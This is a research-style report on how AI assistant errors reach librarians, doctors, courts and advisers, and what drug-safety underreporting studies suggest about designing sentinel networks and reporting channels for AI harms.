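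A survey might have settled how common these requests are. In August 2025, Laird, Marrese and Williams (2025) invited academic library workers to answer two questionnaires, one for staff who process interlibrary loans and one for staff who help people find sources. The surveys closed that September, but no results seem to have appeared. A smaller study, *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* (Jinio and Lastimosa), used 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026. The workers described spending more of their time verifying and correcting AI output.

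| Source | Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 12 of 14 references did not exist | Count, for one paper |
| Yin | 146,932 invented references in 2025 | Estimate from an audit of 111 million references |
| Vergano | ChatGPT generated 15% of emailed questions | Estimate by one library |
| beSpacific | Library users trust AI more and get defensive | Early survey results without numbers |
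| Jinio and Lastimosa | More time goes on verification | Impressions from 19 comments |
| WKAR | Fakes are harder to spot | One librarian's impression |

None of these gives the share of all library requests that involve an AI error, which would be the most useful number for a monitor.

### How doctors traced a poisoning to ChatGPT

The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide was lucky that his illness was strange enough for doctors to investigate. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how they diagnosed him.

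When he arrived at the hospital, he said he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. His blood test showed a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal maximum of 108, even though he had been trying to remove chloride from his diet. It also showed an anion gap of −21. The anion gap is the difference between the main positive and negative ions in the blood, and it is rarely below zero. Common laboratory tests can register bromide as chloride, which would explain both results. After consulting poison specialists, the doctors concluded that he probably had bromide poisoning. He told them about the experiment and ChatGPT only after treatment had improved his condition.

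The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, so they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. ChatGPT could therefore have given the man this advice, but the doctors accept that they will never know what it told him.

A more ordinary injury might never have been traced. If the woman on warfarin had a stomach bleed, her doctor could explain it by the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen. He might write "patient took ibuprofen" in her notes and not ask who had told her it was safe. Published case reports will therefore tend to feature unusual harms, even if common ones do more damage in total.

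Psychiatrists have since published cases too. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with new psychosis associated with chatbot use. A single case can't show how often this happens, and it is hard to know whether the chatbot use contributed to the illness or resulted from it.

Patients sometimes tell clinicians what a chatbot has told them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, describes people who may arrive with a diagnosis from ChatGPT and ask for a particular drug. A psychiatrist can correct any mistake before it does harm, so these consultations could be a good source of near misses if somebody recorded them.

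No survey seems to have counted how many patients clinicians see after harmful chatbot advice. Studies of the chatbots' answers do not provide that number. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another review, discusses an experiment in which both expert and non-expert judges considered only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct. The review notes that the experiment did not measure how many people had received a wrong diagnosis or delayed their treatment.

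### Courts and invented cases

Courts are unusually good at finding invented citations because the claims are in writing, a legal database can show whether a case exists, and the opposing side has a reason to look. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court challenged them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

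That case is one of the early entries in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on content invented by AI, though he includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database misses cases in which the judge overlooked a fake citation or the parties settled before anybody checked it. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

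The numbers appear to be falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, up to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The fourth quarter was only a little over half finished, and at the same pace it would end with about 200 cases. Cases also take time to enter the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, the November total implies that courts had decided about 1,630 of these cases by 17 May, when the database listed only 1,455. That would mean about a tenth were missing, and the share is probably larger for recent weeks. The fall from the first quarter to the third is more reliable than the fourth-quarter figure.

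Charlotin concludes that, all things considered, there aren't that many cases of AI errors in court filings. He may be right about invented citations, which are easy to look up. But a lookup would not catch a real case that does not support the lawyer's argument, and such citations could become a larger share of the errors as invented ones become rarer. Courts also never hear from a tenant who does not sue because her AI assistant wrongly told her that she had no claim.

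### What advisers could see

Advisers on benefits, debt, immigration and tax should be among the best detectors, because they meet people who are about to act on what they have read. These advisers are not known to have published any count of AI errors, though some agencies may keep their own records.

The closest evidence is a collection of UK cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he puts 64% of them in a category made up mostly of people representing themselves, and 18% in a category for lawyers and law firms. Employment Tribunals account for 24% of the cases, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals on matters including benefits, immigration and tax, accounts for 21%. Many of the people in these cases are probably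 similar to an advice centre's clients, except that their errors reached a judge.

Lee warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed cases and can't be used to compare error rates between groups. It also includes documents that advisers prepared for people without a lawyer, so an adviser may pass on an error instead of catching it. Lee is less optimistic than Charlotin. He had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and says he was wrong.

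### What intermediaries miss

Intermediaries see only people who seek help. If an assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she has little reason to visit an adviser. If it wrongly tells her that she does, she may visit one after the authority refuses her claim. Advisers will therefore see more people who were wrongly told they qualify than people who were wrongly told they don't, even if assistants make both errors equally often.

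These detectors often lack the transcript, as the doctors did in the bromide case, and may not know which assistant the person used. A provider can do little with a report that does not identify its product. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the US entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Of the 587 entries that involved lawyers, 466 (79%) listed the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

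AskAway warns that asking "Did you get this from ChatGPT?" can put people on the defensive, and suggests instead asking how they found out about the source. This is also sensible advice for anyone collecting data, because a client who feels accused may deny having used an assistant.

Intermediaries who find a problem usually fix it and move on to the next person. The librarian's job is to find the reader a real article, and a report to OpenAI would not help with that. Doctors likewise report only a small share of suspected drug reactions, even though they have long had official systems for reporting them. In the Michigan case, the librarians' experience did reach the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, but through WKAR's news story.

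Few intermediaries have paid working hours set aside for this work. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources and say whether AI supplied them, and will probably limit how long staff spend on verification. The University of Essex asks people to confirm that AI-generated references exist before they request an interlibrary loan. Both policies are reasonable for a busy library. But if readers discard the fakes themselves, staff will receive fewer bad requests even if the AI assistants haven't improved, so a library that wants to track the problem should record when it introduced such a rule.

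Intermediaries also use AI themselves. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after learning that both sides had used AI. If one side's AI assistant invents a precedent and the other side relies on an AI assistant to check it, the court loses much of its protection against false citations.

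In the earlier example of 10,000 harmful answers, users noticed nothing in 9,000 cases. Suppose that 5% of these users (450) later see an adviser about the same problem. The adviser spots the error in 60% of their cases (270) and learns that it came from an assistant in 40% of those (108). If advisers report one case in ten, the provider receives about 11 reports. If they report nine in ten, it receives 97, more than three times the 30 that came from users. If advisers also asked every client where she got her information, and this let them identify the assistant in 80% of cases instead of 40%, the provider would receive 194 reports.

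### Doctors' feedback on AI-written notes

Some hospitals already collect this kind of information about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical notes. The doctor can compare the draft with what she heard. She uses the scribe directly, so she is not strictly an intermediary, but she does stand between the software and a patient who may never read the notes.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), by Jessica Dai and colleagues, analyzed clinicians' feedback on the AI scribe used at one institution. The researchers believe it is the first study of such risks in real rather than simulated consultations. Clinicians described the scribe's mistakes in their own words, and the hospital could compare the scribe's draft with the edited version. A later paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), explains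 how a hospital can act on patterns in such feedback. For example, if the scribe tends to make mistakes when patients must take a medicine on a schedule, the hospital can tell the scribe's maker and warn its clinicians.

The hospital study also shows the limits of voluntary feedback. Clinicians varied widely in how they used the scribe and what they thought of it. Some may have corrected errors without reporting them, so the researchers caution against taking a lack of feedback to mean that clinicians had no safety concerns. A hospital with the edit history could check for unreported errors by reading a random sample of heavily edited notes that received no feedback.

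*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a second project, which collected 107 comments about a scribe called Hyperscribe over roughly three months in late 2025. Clinicians could comment during or just after a consultation, without leaving the software. The team followed each comment further than the first project did, linking it to an investigation and recording the outcome, such as a fix, a request for more information, or an explanation that the software was working as designed. One issue that needed longer investigation was data from one patient contaminating another's, with no clear cause.

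Recording outcomes separates misunderstandings from faults. But 107 comments do not give an error rate, because nobody can tell how many mistakes clinicians corrected without reporting them.

### Running a sentinel network

A sentinel network avoids some of these problems by asking a small, fixed group of sites to record every AI-related case during set weeks, along with the total number of clients they see. A benefits charity with many branches could run one.

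1. Choose about a dozen branches that differ in size, location and clientele. Volunteers alone won't do, because the branches keenest to take part may be those that have already seen a problem.
2. Define a case before starting. For instance, a client has received information from an AI assistant that an adviser judges to be wrong and that could affect what the client does.
3. Ask every client the same neutral question: "Where have you looked for information about this already?" If she says she searched online, ask whether she read an AI summary at the top of the results, since she may not think of that as using AI.
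4. Count how many clients the branch sees, how many advisers ask, and how many have used an assistant. Branches with no cases should report zero, so that the charity does not confuse "no cases" with "forgot to send the form".
5. Have a second adviser check every case, along with a sample of clients who had used an assistant but whose advisers found nothing wrong.
6. Repeat the exercise at the same branches several times a year, in weeks chosen in advance.

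For each case, the adviser fills in a short form:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Branch, date and case number | No name or address |
| What did the client want to know? | For example, the deadline for an appeal |
| Which assistant did she use, and when? | Name, version if shown, approximate date |
| What did it tell her? | Copied from the conversation with her consent, or from memory |
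| What is wrong with the answer? | The error or omission, and the rule that shows it |
| Had she acted on it? | No; yes, without harm so far; yes, with harm |
| How do we know that it came from AI? | She showed the conversation; she remembers; the adviser is guessing |

Suppose 12 branches take part for four weeks. They see 6,000 clients and ask 4,800 of them about their sources. Of these, 960 had used an assistant, and 72 had received wrong information from it. That is 1.5% of the clients asked, or 7.5% of those who had used an assistant. Dividing by all 6,000 clients would give 1.2%, but that assumes none of the 1,200 clients who weren't asked had received wrong information from an assistant.

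If the clients were a simple random sample, the 95% range for the 7.5% figure would be about 5.8% to 9.2%. The true uncertainty is larger, because clients at one branch tend to have similar problems and see the same advisers.

Neither figure is the assistant's error rate, because errors affect who comes for advice. For simplicity, the following estimates assume that each user asked one question. If people who got a wrong answer were one and a half times as likely to visit the charity as those who got a right one, a 7.5% error rate among visitors would correspond to about 5% among all users. If wrong answers discouraged people from coming, making them half as likely to visit as those with right answers, it would correspond to about 14%. The charity could narrow this range by putting the same questions to the assistants and grading the answers.

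Changes over time are easier to interpret, as long as the same kinds of people keep coming. Suppose the next round at the same branches finds 110 cases among 4,800 clients, over 50% more cases than before. If 1,440 of those clients had used an assistant, the rate among them is 7.6%, practically the same as in the previous round. More people are using assistants, which may justify more advisers but does not suggest that the answers have got worse. A charity that had counted only cases would mistake the increase in use for a decline in the quality of the answers.

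The work takes little staff time. If asking the question takes 30 seconds and filling in a form takes five minutes, 4,800 questions and 72 forms take 46 hours. Over four weeks at 12 branches, that is just under an hour per branch per week, plus the time for second checks. Somebody should pay for that hour, or advisers will skip the question on busy days, when clients may well differ from those who come on quieter days.

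Who runs the network affects what happens to its results. Dai and colleagues point out that a provider knows when it changed the assistant and can fix faults itself, but may ignore what it learns. An outside body has less information and cannot change the assistant, though it can apply public or legal pressure. An organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital with an AI scribe, falls in between. A charity whose clients mostly use ChatGPT at home is an outsider, so it should agree with the provider beforehand who will receive the cases and how quickly they will reply.

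A network of this size is also too small to detect rare errors reliably. If one client in 10,000 has received potentially fatal advice, a round with 4,800 clients has a 62% chance of missing every such case. Branches should report errors this dangerous immediately, even outside recording weeks, but leave cases found outside those weeks out of the rate.

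## What drug safety shows about reports that never arrive

In the earlier calculation, the provider's count depended on whether advisers reported one in ten harmful answers or nine in ten, and both shares were invented. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI errors are reported, but researchers have measured this many times for drug reactions.

### How spontaneous reporting works

Most countries have a spontaneous reporting system for drugs, which relies on people to report suspected harm. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) describes the German system. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient fills in an online form and sends it to the medical profession's drug commission or to a federal authority. The form requires only a few details, such as the patient's date of birth, the reaction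 and the suspected drug. The European Medicines Agency gathers the reports from all EU countries in one database and searches it for safety signals.

A doctor who reports a reaction does not have to prove that the drug caused it. A single report shows very little, but a handful of similar ones can amount to a signal. The reporting system costs little to run and can cover every drug on the market, which no study could do.

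The weakness of drug safety reporting is that somebody has to decide to report. German doctors have a professional duty to report suspected reactions, but Graeff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew this. In another survey, 16.6% of general practitioners had reported a reaction within a year.

### Counting the missing reports

To find out how many reports are missing, researchers search for reactions themselves, for example by going through the records of every patient on a ward. They then check how many of these reactions reached the reporting system. The underreporting rate is

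U = 1 − (reactions reported / reactions found)

If researchers find 200 reactions and the authority has received reports of 12 of them, the underreporting rate is 94%.

That is also the best-known figure in the field. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries, which yielded 43 estimates. The median underreporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. General practice and hospitals did not differ significantly overall, but the results for severe reactions did not follow the same pattern in both:

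| Studies | Reactions counted | Median underreporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 | Mixed | 94% |
| Five in general practice | All | 95% |
| The same five | More serious or severe | 80% |
| Five in hospitals | More serious or severe | 95% |
| 19 on specific combinations of drug and reaction | Serious or severe | 85% |

In general practice, doctors reported severe drug reactions more often than mild ones, but they still failed to report four out of five severe reactions. In the hospital studies, severity seems to have made little difference to how often doctors reported reactions.

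The estimates vary widely around the median. In the middle half of them, the share of reactions that doctors reported ranges from 2% to 18%. The researchers who searched for reactions will also have missed some, so true underreporting may be higher. But many of the unreported reactions were probably mild and already known to regulators.

These studies are also at least 20 years old. Newer estimates tend to cover a single hospital or a single reaction, and they vary even more. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined the records of 500 patients treated at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec between 2018 and 2021. It found 302 serious adverse events, including 17 deaths, and no sign that the hospital had told Health Canada, the national regulator, about any of them. Canada made such reports compulsory for hospitals in December 2019, halfway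 through that period.

The 100% underreporting rate has two weaknesses. The researchers counted an event as reported only if they found a form or note to prove it, so they could have missed some reports. They also counted any harmful event during drug treatment unless something else had clearly caused it, and many such events among hospitalized heart patients will have had other causes.

Reporting rates for severe drug reactions vary widely, according to a review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Staff at an Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. To estimate the true number of cases, an analyst would have to multiply the Canadian reports by 25 and the Australian ones by 1.4.

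### Why doctors do not report

In 1976 a British physician, William Inman, proposed a list of reasons that became known as the "seven deadly sins" of underreporting. Later reviewers have added to the list and do not quite agree on the original seven. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version to sort the reasons given in 65 studies from 36 countries:

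| Reason | What it means | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report or where | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | No time, no interest, or putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
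| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | Having no form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal fears | Worry about a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

The first column gives the percentage of studies that mentioned each factor, not the percentage of doctors it applied to. Ignorance, for example, came up in 86.2% of the studies. A lack of feedback has a low percentage in that column, but it mattered to more than a quarter of respondents in the studies that mentioned it.

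Together, these reasons can block all four steps between a harmful answer and a report. Ignorance can keep a doctor from noticing a reaction or knowing where to report it, insecurity can keep her from connecting it to the drug, and lethargy can keep her from submitting the form. Age, sex and experience had little influence on reporting. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their 2009 review, even though training can in principle correct most of these attitudes.

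The evidence comes largely from surveys, and a doctor who failed to recognise a reaction cannot say in a survey that she failed to report it. In one study only 16.4% of people responded, and none of the 65 studies described those who did not. People who ignore a survey about reporting may well fail to report reactions too.

### What patients report

Patients in many countries can report their own drug reactions, but most don't know they can. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. In the seven that measured awareness, between 44% and 94% of people had not heard of the reporting system. Others thought that reporting was the doctor's job or saw no point once the symptoms had gone, and some in Uganda and Nepal could not afford the postage.

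Knowing about the reporting system is not enough either. *Patients under-reporting adverse drug reactions* (Liotta, 2024) describes an Australian survey of 544 adults, more than half of whom knew they could report a reaction. About three-quarters had experienced one, but fewer than half had reported it, and 39% did not think theirs was serious enough to report.

Al Dweik and colleagues found that people who report mostly want to spare others the same experience. Some also report because their doctor did not take them seriously, so their reports can contain things that doctors leave out. Graeff and colleagues note that patients seem to describe reactions in more detail and with more attention to daily life. *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a study in which patients identified possible new reactions that professionals had not reported.

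News coverage also affects patient reports. Graeff and colleagues recount that when the media discussed the psychiatric effects of hormonal contraceptives, patients' share of the reports rose from 23.5% to 98.6%, and the share of reports about anxiety and depression rose from 10.6% to 38.8%. Women may have been describing a real problem that their doctors had dismissed, or they may have blamed the contraceptive for a common illness after reading about it. The number of reports is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

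### Which cases go missing

If every reaction had the same chance of being reported, the reports would be a small but fair sample. Graeff and colleagues tested this by comparing reports to the German drug commission in 2017 with cases that trained staff had found in four hospital emergency departments:

| | 2,022 spontaneous reports | 2,215 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 61 | 73 |
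| Aged 80 or over | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Median number of drugs taken | 2 | 7 |
| Drugs most often suspected | Cholesterol-lowering drugs (21.2%) | Drugs that prevent blood clots (19.1%) |

Some of these differences have causes other than underreporting. Emergency patients are sicker than most, and the online form does not require doctors to list the patient's other drugs. But new drugs and drugs in the news were prominent in the reports, while sedatives and other drugs that act on the nervous system were prominent in the emergency departments. An analyst who saw only the reports would probably worry too much about new cholesterol drugs and too little about confusion in elderly patients who take several medicines.

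### Hospitals that check their own records

Hospitals have the same problem with all kinds of harm, including infections and surgical errors as well as drug reactions. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm, using the records of 795 patients from October 2004. The first was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers check each record for clues, such as an abnormal blood test or an antidote. If they find one, they look more closely, and a doctor confirms the result. The second was software that searched discharge codes, and the third was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems.

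| Harm | Record review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 328 | 30 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Patient needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for four of 393 events, or 1%. The 393 is the sum of the three totals, so it may count some events twice, but removing duplicates would hardly change the percentage. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes that had won outside recognition. Staff at an average hospital may report even less, though a rate of 1% cannot fall much further.

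The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found a higher share in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that hospital incident systems captured 14% of harmful events. For roughly 60% of all events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. A better reporting form might have helped with the 25%, but not with the 60%.

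A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed about half of events. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 86% to measure improvement, because the follow-up also counted events that hospitals had captured in other surveillance systems. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured a further 16% of events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so hospitals definitely captured only about 35%.

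Even after a hospital captures an event, the report may not reach an outside authority. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events in the follow-up, but hospitals reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Persuading people to report

Training doctors and pharmacists to report drug reactions increases reporting, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled five randomised trials of such training. The odds of a report were 4.74 times as high with training as without it (95% range 2.46 to 9.12). Workshops raised the odds of a report more (6.26 times) than telephone calls did (2.59 times), and the calls may have had no effect.

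The benefit of workshops faded, but it did not disappear within the 16 months that the researchers tracked:

| Months after the training | Odds ratio for workshops | Odds ratio for telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.7 (may be chance) |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 (may be chance) |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.7 (may be chance) |

The trials' results varied widely. In Portugal, one set of workshops and reminder cards raised doctors' reporting about tenfold, and their reports of unexpected reactions, which are the most useful to a regulator, rose about thirtyfold. In another Portuguese trial, phone calls of three to eight minutes raised reporting by 2%. Getting people to take part can also be difficult. In one trial, only 7.9% of those invited agreed.

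Even a fivefold improvement leaves most reactions unreported. The trials counted reports, not the share of reactions reported, but if the odds ratio of 4.74 applied to that share, doctors who had reported 6% of reactions would then report 23%.

*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Israel. One hospital ran a five-month campaign to increase reporting, with posters, lectures, text messages and twice-weekly ward visits, while two control hospitals carried on as usual. During the campaign, the odds of a report were 74 times as high as in the control hospitals. Afterwards, reporting fell almost to its original level.

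The figure of 74 calls for considerable caution because the hospitals collected reports differently. The campaign hospital had put paper binders for reports in its wards, and 285 of its 288 reports came through them. The control hospitals had no binders, so their staff had to use the health ministry's website, where they filed 48 reports and the campaign hospital filed three. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the binders rather than the lectures. But reporting fell after the campaign ended even though the binders stayed, so convenience alone was not enough to sustain it.

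The effects of other programmes also faded. In *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, German doctors reported more for 16 months after their training and then gradually less. In *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, reporting rose at a children's hospital while the programme ran, but a year after the study the team received no spontaneous reports. An organisation that wants more reports should budget for reminders every year, because the effect of a launch campaign will probably wear off.

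### When more reports mean less harm

A campaign can make a product look more dangerous just by making people report more. Suppose that drug A has attracted 60 reports and drug B 90. Intensive checks show that doctors report 6% of the reactions to A and 18% of those to B. To estimate the true number of reactions, an analyst divides the reports by the reporting rate:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
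| Reports | 60 | 90 |
| Reporting rate | 6% | 18% |
| Estimated reactions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Estimate if the analyst assumes 6% for both | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Drug B has half as many reactions as drug A, despite having 50% more reports. If the analyst had corrected both counts with the familiar 6%, she would have concluded that B had caused more harm. Applying the same multiplier to both counts leaves the drugs in the same order, so it cannot correct a misleading comparison.

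The analyst still doesn't know which drug is safer for the next patient. If people had used A ten million times and B one million times, A would have caused one reaction per 10,000 uses and B would have caused five. B would then be more dangerous per use, even though it caused fewer reactions in total.

Even for one drug, a multiplier borrowed from other studies is too crude to estimate the number of reactions. Hazell and Shakir found an interquartile range of 2% to 18% for reporting rates, so drug A's 60 reports could represent 333 to 3,000 reactions. The rate also changes over time. Reports often peak about two years after a drug reaches the market, a pattern called the Weber effect, and news coverage can raise them at any point.

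A multiplier enlarges mistakes too. If 20 of drug A's 60 reports describe symptoms that the drug did not cause, dividing by 6% adds about 333 false reactions to the estimate. A multiplier also cannot correct a count of zero, so Health Canada could not use one to estimate reactions at the Quebec hospital, which reported none.

The better solution is to measure the reporting rate separately for each product. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) does this for a glaucoma medicine and artificial tears. For each, it compares the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 doses in an active surveillance study, which looks for harm instead of waiting for reports. The comparison requires reliable figures on how much of each product people use.

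### Reports that nobody acts on

A report also has to lead to action. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up when each of the 462 drugs went on sale, when somebody first reported the reaction that led to its withdrawal, and when a country first withdrew it.

| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
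|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Reports came sooner for more recent drugs, but action did not come any faster. Hospitals also change little in response to reports. In the 2012 HHS OIG study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed their policies after five.

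The six-year delay does not necessarily reflect negligence. The first report was often a single case, and regulators who withdrew every drug after one suspicious case would soon deprive patients of useful treatments. The study covers only drugs that were later withdrawn, so the first report looks more convincing in hindsight than it would have at the time. The improvement after 1960 may also be smaller than it appears, because the study misses slow withdrawals of recent drugs. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear in the study only if it was withdrawn within about eight years.

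In the same study, case reports were the strongest evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), which is the best argument for spontaneous reporting. A system that misses most reactions can still reveal a dangerous drug if enough of the right cases are reported and somebody reads the reports. It is much worse at showing how many people the drug has harmed.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

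The 94% figure is not an estimate for AI assistants. It is the median of old studies about drug reactions, and the rate for an assistant could be higher or lower. Drugs and assistants differ in ways that affect who notices harm and what a count of reports can mean:

| | Drugs | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Expert involved | Often a prescriber or a pharmacist | Usually nobody |
| Exposure | Sales figures show roughly how many doses people took | Providers can count conversations, but few of these carry any particular risk |
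| Stability | The same tablet for years | New versions, and different answers to the same question |
| Sign of harm | Often a symptom or an abnormal test | Sometimes nothing at all |
| Record | Medical notes and the patient's memory | A transcript, if the provider has kept it |

Most of these differences make harm from an assistant harder to detect. A doctor who prescribes warfarin knows it can cause bleeding and will probably see the patient again, but the woman with the sore knee asked her question alone.

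Reports about AI assistants are also harder to combine because the product changes. A report about ibuprofen from March still applies to ibuprofen in June, but an AI provider may have replaced the model behind its assistant between those months. Adding up reports from both months could then combine a fault that no longer exists with one that has just appeared.

The doctors in the bromide case had to guess what ChatGPT had told their patient, but a provider that has the transcript can read it. The provider can also ask the assistant the same question a thousand times without harming anyone, while nobody could safely test a suspect drug on a thousand patients.

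Some lessons from medicine should carry over despite these differences. Doctors know far more about drugs than most users know about the questions they ask an assistant, yet they often fail to report even severe reactions, so a provider should not assume it will hear about the worst cases. A legal duty to report may achieve little if people don't know about it or nobody checks whether they comply. A deployer should not choose between two assistants by comparing how many complaints each receives.

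Underreporting to AI providers can also be measured the way it is in drug safety. In the sentinel network example, advisers found 72 clients who had received wrong information from an assistant. The charity could ask each client whether they had already told the provider. If two had, the underreporting rate would be 97%, with a 95% range of about 90% to 99.7%. That rate would apply only to people who sought the charity's advice. If the provider then made reporting easier, the charity could ask again in its next round, but with about 72 cases it would detect only a large improvement.

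## Building a reporting channel that a non-expert can use

In the earlier example of 10,000 harmful answers, 1,000 users noticed the harm, 500 of them traced it to the assistant and 30 filed a report. A prominent button might get more of the 500 to report. A better form could help people who suspect the assistant but cannot say what it got wrong, and a question sent a few weeks later could reach some who never connected the harm to the assistant.

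### Who reports, and to whom

Users can see the conversation, but those who still believe a wrong answer won't report it. The channel should therefore also accept reports from relatives, advisers, clinicians and the deployer's own staff. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. Second-hand reports are less reliable and often lack a transcript, which is a good reason to ask reporters how they know what happened, but not to turn them away.

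Deciding who should run the channel is harder. As with a sentinel network, a provider can fix faults but may ignore them, and an outsider has less information. A deployer can also help the person affected, for instance by reopening a benefits claim. An independent body is easier to trust and can compare products, but it needs funding. Many outside audits depend on grants, and Dai and colleagues point out that many of the organisations behind them disappear.

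An independent body may not need new legal powers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers. California already has a portal for confidential public reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But it accepts only reports of "critical safety incidents", a category meant for catastrophic risks, so a stomach bleed after bad advice about ibuprofen would not qualify.

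A charity or hospital should probably run its own channel and forward reports to the provider. Its clients then have one place to go, and somebody who knows them reads the report first.

The threshold for reporting should be low enough that people can report an answer because something bad happened, because somebody told them it was wrong, or simply because they are worried. A user who returns to say "The pharmacist says I should never have taken these together" has described a near miss or worse, so the assistant could offer to turn the message into a report.

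### Ask what happened, not what went wrong

Suppose the woman with the sore knee has a stomach bleed. Her daughter can report that her mother asked the assistant about ibuprofen, took it for three weeks and ended up in hospital, but not whether the assistant overlooked the warfarin or had learned something false about it.

Several existing channels ask people to diagnose the problem they are reporting. Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?* explains that Perplexity, an AI search service, wants a description of the error and the expected result. Someone who needed to ask the question probably doesn't know the expected result. OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks people who think something is illegal to name the specific law if they can. California's portal must ask why an incident qualifies as critical, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack.

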